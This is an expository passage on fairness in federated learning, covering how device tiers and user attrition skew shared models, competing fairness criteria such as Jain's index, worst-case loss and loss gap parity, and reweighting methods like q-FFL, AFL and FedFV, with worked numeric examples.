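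Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, tested the first response on a model that predicts where a phone will go next. Their two weeks of records from a mobile operator in a European capital covered 53,253 phones of 178 models. They sorted the phone models into three tiers by age, price and computing speed. High-tier phones made up 48.5% of the sample and low-tier phones 22.1%.

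The tiers differed in the data they produced as well as in speed. Owners of low-tier phones moved around a smaller area, visited less varied places and were slightly more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods. High-tier phones recorded longer journeys, averaging 155 points each compared with 99 for low-tier phones, and so supplied more training examples per owner. In a plain average, owners of expensive phones would therefore have more influence, both because there were more of them and because each supplied more data.

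For the training experiment, Zanella and colleagues divided the phones among three simulated silos, each acting as one client, and ran ten rounds of FedAvg. This setup is closer to an operator with three regional data centres than to thousands of separate phones, and it leaves out battery, Wi-Fi and deadlines. They measured unfairness as the share of the variation in prediction error that a phone's tier accounts for.

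| Phones used in training | Mean error | Median error | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of tiers | 737 m | 308 m | (baseline) |
| No low-tier phones | 738 m | 314 m | −16.23% |
| Equal shares of each tier | 731 m | 313 m | +34.49% |

Excluding low-tier phones left the mean error almost unchanged but reduced fairness by 16.23%. Excluding them also reduced fairness under FedProx, a training method that keeps each client's local training closer to the shared model, where the unfairness measure was about 22% higher than with the natural mix. Pooling all the data on one server gave the lowest median error, 274 metres, but was 6.87% less fair than the federated baseline, so here too the gap did not come mainly from federated training.

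It is less clear how much the owners of cheap phones lost. The 16.23% is a relative change in a statistical measure, and Zanella and colleagues do not report each tier's error in metres. People who move around less are generally easier to predict, so low-tier owners could have had the smaller errors all along. The gap between the tiers widened when their data were removed and narrowed when they had an equal share, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the model served them worse.

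A phone model can also be in the minority because few people own it. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) used nine phone models to photograph the same pictures on the same monitor in a dark room, so any differences between the photographs came from the cameras and their software. They then simulated federated training, with each phone model's share of clients based on the market. The Samsung Galaxy S6 and S9 made up 65% of the clients. Accuracy on the other seven phone models was 3.2% to 16.9% lower than on these two.

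A phone's share did not fully explain its accuracy. The Galaxy S22 had the third-largest share, at 12%, but the lowest accuracy. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues left out one phone model at a time and measured accuracy on the missing one. Accuracy fell for the S9, as expected, but rose for several older phones with simpler image processing. Giving those phones more weight in the average would not necessarily have helped their owners.

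HeteroSwitch proposes a method of the same name that makes the training photographs more varied instead of changing the weights. If the shared model already does well on a client's photographs, the client randomly alters their colour balance and brightness before training, so that the model relies less on the look of common cameras. Across the nine phone models, this raised accuracy on the worst-served one from 61.2% to 64.7% and cut the variance between them by 79.5%. On a collection of real users' photographs from more than a thousand types of device, the variance fell by only 6.3%, which is probably a better guide to the method's effect in practice.

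### Smaller models for weaker phones

Horváth and colleagues' system, FjORD, lets weak phones train part of the model instead of excluding them. A neural network consists of layers of units, and FjORD gives the units in each layer a fixed order. With layers of 100 units, the weakest phones might train only the first 20 in each layer, the next tier the first 40, and the strongest all 100, so each smaller model is part of the larger ones.

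Narrowing the layers saves a lot of computation, because the number of connections between two layers is the product of their widths. Two full layers of 100 units have 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections. Narrowed to 20 units each, they have 20 × 20 = 400, or 4% as many. In one network that Horváth and colleagues tested, the full model had 11 million parameters and the narrowest version had 456,000.

At each local training step, a phone picks a random width, up to the widest it can handle, and trains that version of the network. Strong phones therefore also train the narrow versions, so the first units learn to work without the others. The server then averages each part of the network across only the phones able to train it. With five equally common tiers of phone, every phone contributes to the innermost part, but only the strongest fifth contribute to the outermost.

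This lets data from weak phones influence the core of the model but not the other 96% or so of its parameters. If the owners of these phones write differently from owners of strong phones, the core has to capture the difference. They may also have to use a narrow version of the finished model, and narrower versions were generally less accurate in the experiments.

The tests of FjORD do not show whether owners of weak phones are better off. Horváth and colleagues compared it with an alternative in which weak phones drop units at random. FjORD was more accurate by 1.5 to 34.9 percentage points on small photographs, depending on the model's width, and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on handwritten characters. But they created the device tiers artificially and measured accuracy on all clients' test data combined. They also divided the photographs among clients at random, so owners of weak phones had no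 distinctive needs that the model could fail to meet.

Google's TEE system addresses the same problem by training on a server, so a phone's speed hardly matters. But a cheap phone still has to run the finished model, so its hardware limits what its owner can use.

### When badly served users leave

People can also drop out of the average when they give up on the product. If a keyboard's suggestions are useless to a minority of users, some of them will switch to another keyboard. The next model then learns from fewer of them and works even worse for those who stay.

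Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this into a formal model. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ at time $t$, $R_k$ the group's average loss under the current model, $\nu(R_k)$ the fraction of them who stay, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

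The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises. After each step, the developer retrains the model on whoever is left.

The one-parameter example from the previous section shows how fast this can happen. The majority is best served by a setting of 0 and the minority by a setting of 1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the parameter and its best setting, and training sets the parameter to the minority's share of users. Suppose the service starts with 900 majority and 100 minority users, 90 new majority and 10 new minority users join each month, and the fraction of each group that leaves each month equals that group's loss.

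| Month | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 981 | 29 | 2.9% | 0.94 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 1,070 | 12 | 1.1% | 0.98 | 0.011 |

After two months, nearly all the remaining minority users are newcomers who have not yet left. The average loss has fallen by almost nine-tenths because the people with high losses have left. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that as a badly served group shrinks, it counts for less in the overall figures, which can improve while the group's own results get worse.

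One group can come to dominate even when both start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed two groups of the same size, one best served by −1 and the other by 1, with a squared loss and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users staying. Training at first gives 0, which treats both groups alike, but this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the model moves towards it, the other group loses more users, and the imbalance grows. In general, the outcome depends on how much worse the model serves one group when the other gains weight, and on how readily dissatisfied users leave. If people rarely leave over bad suggestions, the balance can hold.

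Their evidence on whether real people would leave is limited. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets, with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English, and paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype ten tweets each with the help of one of the systems. Each person then said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers put the answers into the formula to simulate what would happen over time. With an alternative training method that protects the worst-served group, median retention among people retyping African-American English rose from 0.7 to 0.85. But these people were copying tweets assigned to them and may not have spoken the dialect. They also only said what they would do, and saying they would leave is easier than switching keyboards.

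This experiment did not use federated learning, and phones differ from it in a way that could weaken the loop. Training on a phone runs in the background, so dissatisfied users who ignore every suggestion but keep typing still supply the same text for training. Their weight in the average falls only if they opt out, type less or change keyboards. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, accept passive participation as a reasonable assumption for phones. They apply their own model of departure to institutions, such as hospitals, which have to pay for computing and legal compliance. In their simulations, an institution stays in a round only if the shared model is more accurate on its data than its own local model.

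A theoretical paper, *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), extends the idea to tipping points, where a small drop in participation makes the shared model worse, which leads to a larger drop. It also notes that nobody can directly observe how participation responds to the model's quality in a deployed system.

No one appears to have published a case of the full loop in a deployed federated system. To find one, an operator would have to track how well successive models serve a particular group and how many of its members remain. Google's published results include neither figure, and an operator that avoids collecting information about its users may be unable to tell which of them belong to the group.

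## What it means to treat users of a shared model fairly

A shared model can work worse for some people without being unfair to them. Someone who types random strings will get poor suggestions from any keyboard. A critic who calls a difference in performance unfair needs an argument about what the operator owes its users, and a criterion for telling a fair model from an unfair one. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and a model that is fair by one is often unfair by another.

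### The complaint and the replies to it

The case for minority users rests on four premises:

1. They help to build the model by lending it data, battery charge and computing time.
2. They get a worse product than other users.
3. They did not choose how the server weights their updates.
4. The operator could serve them better at modest cost to everyone else.

If all four are true, the operator owes these users a better model or a good reason for not providing one.

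Device owners help to build the shared model, so a complaint from them differs from an ordinary complaint about a product. A left-handed person who finds only right-handed scissors in a shop has not helped to make the scissors. Each device owner gives up little, but the operator could not build the model without them. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) argues that clients bear real burdens and should get enough in return for taking part.

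The third premise is hard to dispute. Developers decide how the server weights updates and how long it waits for them. Device owners can opt out, but the next model will then be trained on even less data from people like them.

The other two premises are empirical. The evidence for the second comes almost entirely from simulations. The fourth seems to hold in the one-parameter example, where a setting of 0 suits 90% of users and a setting of 1 suits the other 10%. Moving the shared value from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts each minority user's loss from 0.81 to 0.64 and raises each majority user's from 0.01 to 0.04. The average loss rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, which seems modest. But the premise fails on a keyboard with a single suggestion slot, where showing the minority's word means hiding the majority's.

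The simplest defence of plain averaging is that it does the most good in total. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) classes FedAvg as utilitarian for this reason. If people benefit each time a suggestion is right, even the extra weight for heavy typists makes sense, because they will see the most suggestions. But averaging is meant to lower average loss, which is only a stand-in for benefit. A wrong word may mean an extra keystroke for one person and make the feature useless to another. Long local training can also move the model away from the lowest average loss. Someone who accepts that the total benefit is as high as possible can still object to how the operator divides it.

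Another reply is that a worse model may still be better than none. Donahue and Kleinberg point out in *Model-sharing Games* that clients have to choose between joining the shared model and keeping a local one. The reply is persuasive for a phone with a few hundred sentences, whose local model would probably be poor. It is less persuasive for hospitals. In *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided images of the digestive tract among five simulated hospitals. Models that each hospital trained alone averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the shared model from FedAvg, although the lowest score was slightly higher with the shared model (82.2%, up from 80.5%). For six real medical centres with photographs of skin lesions, the average was almost the same either way, but the shared model raised the lowest score from 41.1% to 48.5%.

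Even when everyone gains from taking part, the operator has to justify how it divides the gains. Defenders of an unequal division can argue that users who contribute more deserve more, a view that has its own fairness criterion.

### Equal performance, and a forgiving index

Most work on client-level fairness starts from equality. By the usual definition, which *FedGA* (2025) adopts, one model is fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients. The common measure of uniformity is the variance. If $a_k$ is the model's accuracy for client $k$, and $\bar a$ is the average over $K$ clients, the variance is

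$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

Some papers report its square root, the standard deviation, and *FedGA* adds the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Another popular choice is Jain's index:

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{K\sum_k a_k^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 when every client has the same accuracy. *FedPCD* (2026) reports it alongside the standard deviation because the measure does not change when every client's accuracy grows by the same factor.

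The index comes from research on computer networks, where it was used to measure how evenly users share a resource such as bandwidth. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* gives the example of dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. If ten people get two dollars each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.1, the fraction of people who got any money.

Accuracies rarely differ that much, so the index stays close to 1. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for nine tenths of users and 60% accurate for the rest. The average is 0.87 and the average of the squares is 0.765, so

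$$J=\frac{0.87^2}{0.765}=0.989.$$

The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale as running from 0 for highly unfair to 1 for most fair. By that description, a reader would take a score of 0.989 to mean almost perfectly fair, even though the badly served tenth of users see four times as many errors as everyone else.

The network paper also proves that Jain's index cannot fall below $4R/(R+1)^2$ when the best score is $R$ times the worst. For accuracies between 60% and 90%, $R$ is 1.5, so the index is at least 0.96 however many users have the lowest accuracy. When nine tenths of users have 90% accuracy and the rest have 60%, the index is 0.989. Computed from the same users' error rates, 10% and 40%, it is 0.68. The network paper treats the choice of what to measure, here accuracy or error rate, as a separate problem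 from measuring equality.

The index also makes large gaps in real results look mild. At the six centres with skin photographs, Guo and colleagues report an index of 0.945 for FedAvg, although its accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 95.2%. A method that sorts clients into clusters scored 0.873, with accuracy ranging from 23.2% to 85.7%. Accuracy for the worst-served client, or the worst-served tenth of clients, is much easier to interpret.

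### Levelling down and the worst-served client

However equality is measured, a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the people it serves well, which helps nobody. This problem is known as *levelling down*.

Guo and colleagues used the digestive-tract images to compare FedAvg with their own method, which trains three shared models and lets each hospital use the one that fits it best.

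| | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy | Standard deviation | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 2.3 points | 0.999 |
| Choice of three models | 83.9% | 92.8% | 99.8% | 6.1 points | 0.996 |

FedAvg scores as fairer on both measures of equality, but its accuracy is lower for the worst-served users, for the best-served users and on average. It is hard to see which users would have a complaint about the method in the second row that switching to FedAvg would resolve.

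The *best worst case* criterion avoids this result. It selects the model whose highest client loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_w\,\max_k\,F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, as before. Gaps between clients do not matter in themselves. The criterion is close to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. In the one-parameter example it gives $w=0.5$, where every user loses 0.25. Applied to groups of people instead of clients, the same idea gives worst-group performance.

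A fairness measure described as Rawlsian can still reward levelling down, which makes some clients worse off without helping the least advantaged. Carey and Wu score a method by the least advantaged client's accuracy gain over FedAvg, minus the average gain of the other clients. A method that leaves the least advantaged client's accuracy unchanged and lowers everyone else's by five points therefore scores +5.

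### A user whose typing is hard to predict

Both equal performance and the best worst case compare clients' losses directly, but some people are harder to predict than others under any model. Suppose that nine users in ten have the loss $w^2$, as before. The tenth has the loss $(w-1)^2+3$, which is lowest at $w=1$ but never falls below 3 because this user types so many order numbers.

| Criterion | Shared value | Loss of a predictable user | Loss of the unpredictable user |
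|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.81 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Best worst case | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal losses | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Equal losses require a setting of 2, which suits nobody. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) show in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that this problem is general. If all losses must be equal, no client's loss can be lower than the minimum the hardest client could reach. Minimizing the largest loss is less wasteful, but it fits the model entirely to the unpredictable user, because that user's loss is the larger one at every setting between 0 and 1.

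Erraji and colleagues propose equalising the *loss gap* instead. If $F_k^*$ is the lowest loss that a model of the same type could reach on client $k$'s own data, the gap is

$$r_k(w)=F_k(w)-F_k^*.$$

A model satisfies *$\varepsilon$-loss gap parity* if the variance of these gaps across clients is at most $\varepsilon$. Loss parity limits the variance of the losses themselves in the same way. In the example, the predictable users' best loss is 0 and the unpredictable user's is 3, so at $w=0.5$ everyone has a gap of 0.25. Loss gap parity captures the minority user's complaint better than equal loss does, because it measures what people lose by sharing a model, not how hard they are to predict.

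Loss gap parity requires an estimate of $F_k^*$, the lowest loss client $k$ could reach, and 25 sentences on a phone are too few to estimate it well. A large model could memorise those sentences and reach a loss near zero, which would make the gap look enormous, even though that model might do worse than the shared one on new sentences. Erraji and colleagues study small numbers of institutions, where this should matter less. Loss gap parity also doesn't rule out levelling down. Erraji and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, pushing harder for equal gaps lowered overall performance without further helping the clients with the largest gaps.

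A client's data may also be hard to predict because the client is disadvantaged. Carey and Wu describe a network of three hospitals that train a model to classify brain tumours in scans:

- If one hospital gets less funding and has an inferior scanner, they suggest aiming for equal performance.
- If one is rural and sees too few patients to train a good model, the others might join mainly to help it, as Rawls's principle would suggest.
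- If one had the same funding but made less effort to collect good images, the network might reward the others. This is fairness by *desert*.
- If all made the same effort but see different tumours, the network might simply aim for the best overall accuracy.

If fairness means an equal gap between each client's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve on its data, a worse result for the hospital with the inferior scanner would count as fair, since no model could do much better on its images. The data alone cannot show whether that is right. Carey and Wu use the unpredictability left in a client's data to identify both the least advantaged client under Rawls's principle and the least deserving client under desert. Blurred scans from an underfunded hospital and from a careless one can score the same on this measure, so telling disadvantage from carelessness requires knowing why the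 scans are blurred.

### Groups that client scores cannot reveal

All these criteria treat a client as one unit, which is reasonable when the client is a phone with one owner. A hospital's average can hide a group of its patients. Suppose that at every hospital 5% of patients belong to a certain ethnic group, and that a model is 52% accurate for them and 92% accurate for everyone else. Each hospital then measures

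$$0.95\times 92\%+0.05\times 52\%=90\%.$$

The variance across hospitals is zero, Jain's index is 1, and the worst-served client has 90% accuracy. No client-level measure would show the 40-point difference.

*Group fairness* compares people by group, whichever clients hold their data. For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLOCALFAIR*, use two standard definitions. Write $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true outcome and $G$ for the group. *Demographic parity* requires both groups to get positive predictions at the same rate:

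$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=0).$$

*Equalised odds* requires this separately among people whose true outcome is positive and among those whose true outcome is negative:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=0)\quad\text{for } y=0,1.$$

For detecting a disease, equalised odds is usually the more sensible criterion, because rates of illness can differ between groups. For a next-word model, the natural counterpart is equal accuracy for each group, because the model has no positive outcome to distribute among them.

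Either definition can apply globally, to everyone's data combined, or locally, within each client. Meerza and colleagues stress that fairness at one level doesn't guarantee fairness at the other. Suppose a shared model finds 90% of cases among men and 70% among women at one clinic, and the reverse at a second clinic of the same size and mix. Overall it finds 80% for both sexes, but each clinic has a 20-point gap. Now suppose it finds 90% of cases in both sexes at the first clinic and 60% in both at the second, so neither clinic has a gap. If 90% of the men with the disease go to the first clinic and 90% of the women with it go to the second, the model finds 87% of men's cases overall and 63% of women's.

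Local group fairness matters to patients at a particular hospital, but it has no meaning on a phone that has only one person's data. Only a global comparison, across all phones, can reveal a group that the keyboard serves badly. To make that comparison, the operator needs either to know which owners belong to the group or to have a way of computing group results without learning who belongs to it.

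### Equal participation

Some researchers judge fairness by who takes part in training instead of how well the model works. *FairEquityFL* (2025), a study of connected vehicles, applies Jain's index to how often the server selects each client. A looser version sets a minimum number of rounds for each client. *FairEquityFL* notes that a perfect score is almost impossible because clients are sometimes unavailable.

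*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) measures how evenly clients benefit over the whole of training, after adjusting for their availability. The adjustment avoids holding the server responsible for phones that were switched off. But it also means that a model may count as fair even if people whose phones are seldom on Wi-Fi benefit little from it, and their absence was one of the original reasons for concern.

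Equal participation does not ensure equal results. In Hao and colleagues' digit experiment, every client had the same chance of selection, but the shared model still served the outnumbered even-digit clients much worse. Unequal participation is one cause of unequal service, and operators can measure it without knowing anything about their users, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how well the model serves them.

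### Should larger contributors get more?

Contribution-based fairness, also called *collaborative fairness*, rewards clients according to how much they improve the shared model. Developers often estimate this with the *Shapley value*, the change in the model's performance when a client joins, averaged over every order in which the clients could join. Clients with low values may get smaller payments or a deliberately weaker model.

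Taik and colleagues argue that scoring clients by their contribution protects the system rather than the people it serves. A client with unusual data can score low simply because that data does little to improve accuracy for the majority. When the client is a hospital, the weaker model affects its patients. Taik and colleagues regard keeping out *free-riders*, who take the model and contribute nothing, as a matter of security rather than fairness. Honest clients with unusual data can also look like attackers.

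Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, make a strong case for rewarding contribution in some situations. They imagine two hospitals, A and B, where A has less data. If A is small and poor, it is reasonable to aim for similar error rates at both. But if A has the same resources as B and has put less effort into collecting data, equal error rates would leave B's effort unrewarded.

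They define both aims for clients $i$ and $j$ with errors $\mathrm{err}_i$ and $\mathrm{err}_j$. *Egalitarian fairness* limits the ratio $\mathrm{err}_i/\mathrm{err}_j$ to some constant $\lambda$ for every pair. *Proportional fairness* compares errors with amounts of data. Where $n_i\le n_j$, it requires

$$\mathrm{err}_i\le\alpha\,\frac{n_j}{n_i}\,\mathrm{err}_j.$$

Under exact proportionality, a hospital with five times as much data as another has a fifth of the other's error. Exact proportionality is therefore compatible with equal errors only if the hospitals have equal amounts of data.

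In their simplified model, each hospital estimates an average from noisy records, and the true averages differ somewhat between hospitals. A hospital that works alone has an error of $\mu/n$, where $\mu$ is the amount of noise and $n$ is its number of records, so without sharing, error is exactly inversely proportional to the number of records. The shared model weights each hospital by its number of records, as FedAvg does. In the worked example, the noise is 10, the variance between hospitals' true averages is 1, and the small hospital has six records.

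| Large hospital's records | Small hospital's error, alone | Small hospital's error, shared | Large hospital's error, alone | Large hospital's error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 |

With 20 records at the large hospital, both hospitals gain from sharing, and the small hospital's error is slightly lower than proportionality would imply. With 30, neither gains. With 40, both would be better off alone, because the shared model mostly reflects the large hospital, while the small one's records make it slightly less accurate for the large one. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that whenever a shared model gives a smaller client more than its proportional error, at least one client would do better by leaving. They also prove a limit on inequality, under which the small hospital's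 error in the 40-record case can be at most nine times the large one's. Here it is 6.9 times.

Contribution-based fairness can be partly defended against the charge that it serves only the system. Where clients can leave, and their amounts of data reflect choices they made, both sides could accept a bargain in which clients benefit in proportion to what they contribute. On the practical side, Mukhtiar and colleagues warn that a server that treats every client alike, whatever it contributes, may struggle to attract clients with good data.

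Neither argument applies well to keyboards. People do not type more to earn better suggestions, and how often they charge their phones has no bearing on what they deserve. Even when the clients are institutions, their contributions are hard to reduce to one number. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, measured how much each client added to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and its demographic parity. The three measures were largely independent, and no client ranked first on all of them.

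### What researchers have chosen to measure

Taik and colleagues audited 121 papers on bias and fairness in federated learning, published by the end of 2024, and sorted them by the kind of fairness each addresses.

| Kind of fairness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Group fairness | 34.0% |
| Performance across clients | 28.0% |
| Reward by contribution | 21.6% |
| Participation | 8.4% |
| Surveys and other work | 8.0% |

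The audit's text gives the share of papers on contribution as almost a third, but its count of 26 papers matches the 21.6% figure.

The audit identifies five pitfalls, one of which is confusing protection of the system with protection of its users. Another is defining fairness purely in terms of servers and clients, without asking whom a client represents or who is harmed when the model fails. A third is that most remedies address only one stage of the process, usually client selection or the averaging of updates, and don't change earlier decisions, such as what the model should predict.

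Few papers consider more than one kind of fairness at once, although a single project can raise several. Taik and colleagues give the example of banks that train a shared fraud detector. Each bank wants the model to perform well on its own customers and also needs it to treat groups of customers alike. A scheme that pays banks according to their contribution might penalise those that serve minority populations.

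The remaining pitfall is a mismatch between the harms that papers cite and the data they use. Many papers mention hospitals or lenders and then divide a standard dataset, such as CIFAR-10, into artificial clients, with a rare class of image standing in for a disadvantaged group. Fewer than 10% of the papers, and only one of the 26 on contribution, included tests on data from the field their methods were meant for.

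## Changing how updates are weighted and combined

A server can try to help badly served clients while still sending everyone the same model. The simplest way is to keep averaging the clients' updates but change how much weight each one gets. A more drastic way is to replace the average with a rule that limits how far one client's update can work against another's. Researchers have tested both almost entirely in simulation.

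### Training for the worst mixture of clients

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed *agnostic federated learning*, or AFL, in 2019. FedAvg fixes client $k$'s weight at $n_k/n$. AFL leaves the weights open and trains the model for the least favourable ones. Zhao and Joshi, in *A Dynamic Reweighting Strategy for Fair Federated Learning*, give an objective equivalent to

$$\min_w\,\max_\lambda\,\sum_k\lambda_kF_k(w),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1,$$

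where $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, as before. For any given model, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, so AFL aims for the best worst case.

In the two-group example, a setting of 0 suits 90% of users and a setting of 1 suits the other 10%. If the minority has a total weight of $\lambda$, the weighted loss is smallest at a shared setting of $w=\lambda$, where it equals $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. That value is largest at $\lambda=0.5$, so AFL settles there. Each minority user then counts nine times as much as each majority user, the shared setting is 0.5, and every user has a loss of 0.25.

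AFL can be difficult to use on a real network. Zhao and Joshi warn that it may train unstably because it concentrates on one client at a time, and one client's update is much noisier than an average of many. Wang and colleagues write in their 2021 paper on fair averaging that AFL can handle only dozens of clients.

### Raising losses to a power

A method called q-FFL, which Li, Sanjabi, Beirami and Smith also proposed in 2019, lets a developer choose a point between the plain average and the worst case. It minimises

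$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the client's usual weight and $q\ge 0$ is a number the developer sets. The gradient of each term is $p_k\,F_k(w)^q\,\nabla F_k(w)$, so in effect q-FFL multiplies a client's usual weight by its loss to the power $q$. With $q=0$ nothing changes. As $q$ grows without limit, q-FFL turns into AFL, as Hahn, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making*, point out.

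With $q=1$, the best setting in the example satisfies $0.9\,w^3=0.1\,(1-w)^3$, which gives $w\approx0.325$.

| Rule | Shared value | Loss of a majority user | Loss of a minority user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($q=0$) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| $q=1$ | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.14 |
| $q=5$ | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each further reduction in the minority user's loss increases the majority's loss by more. Moving from the plain average to $q=1$ adds a total of 2.4 units of loss across the nine majority users for every unit it removes from the tenth user. Moving from $q=1$ to the worst-case rule adds 6.3 units for every unit removed.

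A compromise may also suit nobody. Suppose the feature is useful only to people whose preferred setting is within 0.2 of the shared value. The plain average then serves 90% of users, while $q=1$ and the worst-case rule serve no one, even though both look fairer in the table. Squared loss doesn't reveal this because it falls with every reduction in distance, whether or not the user would notice it.

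Reweighting lowers the majority's accuracy much less when one model can fit both groups well. Zhao and Joshi tested this by predicting income from census records, where one of 30 clients held all the records of people with PhDs, and by classifying pictures of clothing, with 20 clients for each of three garments. Their method weights each client by its loss under the previous round's model and trains only on the clients with the highest losses. The table gives accuracy for each group.

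| Group | FedAvg | q-FFL | Zhao and Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with PhDs | 65.6% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Everyone else | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Shirts | 70.7% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Pullovers | 77.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| T-shirts | 85.3% | 83.2% | 79.1% |

On the census data, the minority gained ten points of accuracy with no measurable loss for anyone else. On the clothing data, T-shirts lost 2.1 points under q-FFL and 6.2 under Zhao and Joshi's method, which moved them from the highest accuracy of any group to the lowest. Average accuracy on clothing still rose from 77.7% to 82.9% with q-FFL and 81.4% with Zhao and Joshi's method, so reweighting doesn't always lower the average. But accuracy on shirts under FedAvg varied by 13 points between runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

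Choosing $q$ is difficult in practice. Zhao and Joshi report that the original experiments used $q=5$ for one dataset and $q=0.001$ for another, a collection of Shakespeare's lines. Emphasising high losses more strongly can also backfire. When they raised the power of the loss in their own method from 2 to 11, accuracy for people with PhDs fell from 75.6% to 71.7%, probably because training became less stable.

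### When a high loss is misleading

All these methods treat a high loss as a sign that the model serves a client badly, but it may only mean that the client is hard to predict. In the earlier example, the tenth user types many order numbers and has a loss of $(w-1)^2+3$. With $q=1$, the added 3 raises the shared value from about 0.325 to about 0.545, although this user's preferred setting is still 1. The order numbers give the user extra influence over an unrelated parameter. Equalising loss gaps would avoid this where the server can estimate them.

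Poor sensors cause a similar problem. In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024) warn that noisy data can distort weights of this kind. They divided photographs from ten classes among five simulated clients and trained with FedAvg. When all clients had clean images, the model recognised 72% of the images in its worst class. When they added noise to two clients' images, the figure fell to 48% on those clients and 61% on the three clean ones.

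Owners of cheap cameras are worse served and might deserve more weight, but giving them more weight would also mean training more on distorted images. Selialia and colleagues derive their weights from features of the images and require performance on the best-served class to stay above a set minimum. They report improvements of up to 41% for the worst-served class in experiments on standard image collections.

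A client can also gain weight by overstating its loss. With $q=1$, a client that reports twice its true loss doubles its weight, and with $q=5$ it multiplies its weight by 32. The server cannot check the report without seeing the client's data. An institution that wants a shared model to suit its own customers has a reason to exaggerate, whereas a phone's owner would have to tamper with the software to do so.

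Even an honestly reported loss reveals something about the client's data, and Zhao and Joshi note that the usual algorithm for q-FFL requires clients to send other quantities besides their updates. Their own method requires a phone to report its loss first and then wait for instructions on whether to train, which gives the owner more time to unplug it.

Hahn and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that the server has too little information for setting the weights. If 20 hospitals with 1,000 records each take part in a round, 20,000 records help improve the model, but the server has only 20 losses from which to set the weights. The shortage is worse with phones. At the scale of the early Gboard model, which had 1.5 million users and 3,000 rounds, the server would receive a loss from most phones rarely, if at all.

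Most existing methods calculate weights afresh in each round by combining each client's usual weight with its latest loss. Hahn and colleagues propose carrying information over between rounds, as an investor adjusts a portfolio after each day's returns. They also convert losses to a bounded range before using them, which should reduce the influence of outliers and of clients that misreport their losses.

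### Removing conflicts between updates

FedFV, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, edits the updates before averaging them. If client $a$'s update $g_a$ conflicts with client $b$'s update $g_b$ (their inner product is negative), the server replaces it with

$$g_a-\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_b\rVert^2}\,g_b.$$

This removes the part of $g_a$ that points against $g_b$ by projecting $g_a$ onto the plane at right angles to $g_b$.

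In the earlier example, two clients sent the updates (−5, 1) and (1, 1). Their average, (−2, 1), made the second client worse off. The inner product of the two updates is −4, so FedFV changes the first to (−3, 3) and the second to about (0.23, 1.15). The new average, (−1.38, 2.08), points in a direction that helps both clients. FedFV then shrinks this average to the length of the original one.

With more clients, the order of the projections matters because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. FedFV therefore resolves conflicts with the highest-loss clients last. It can also let those clients keep their original updates.

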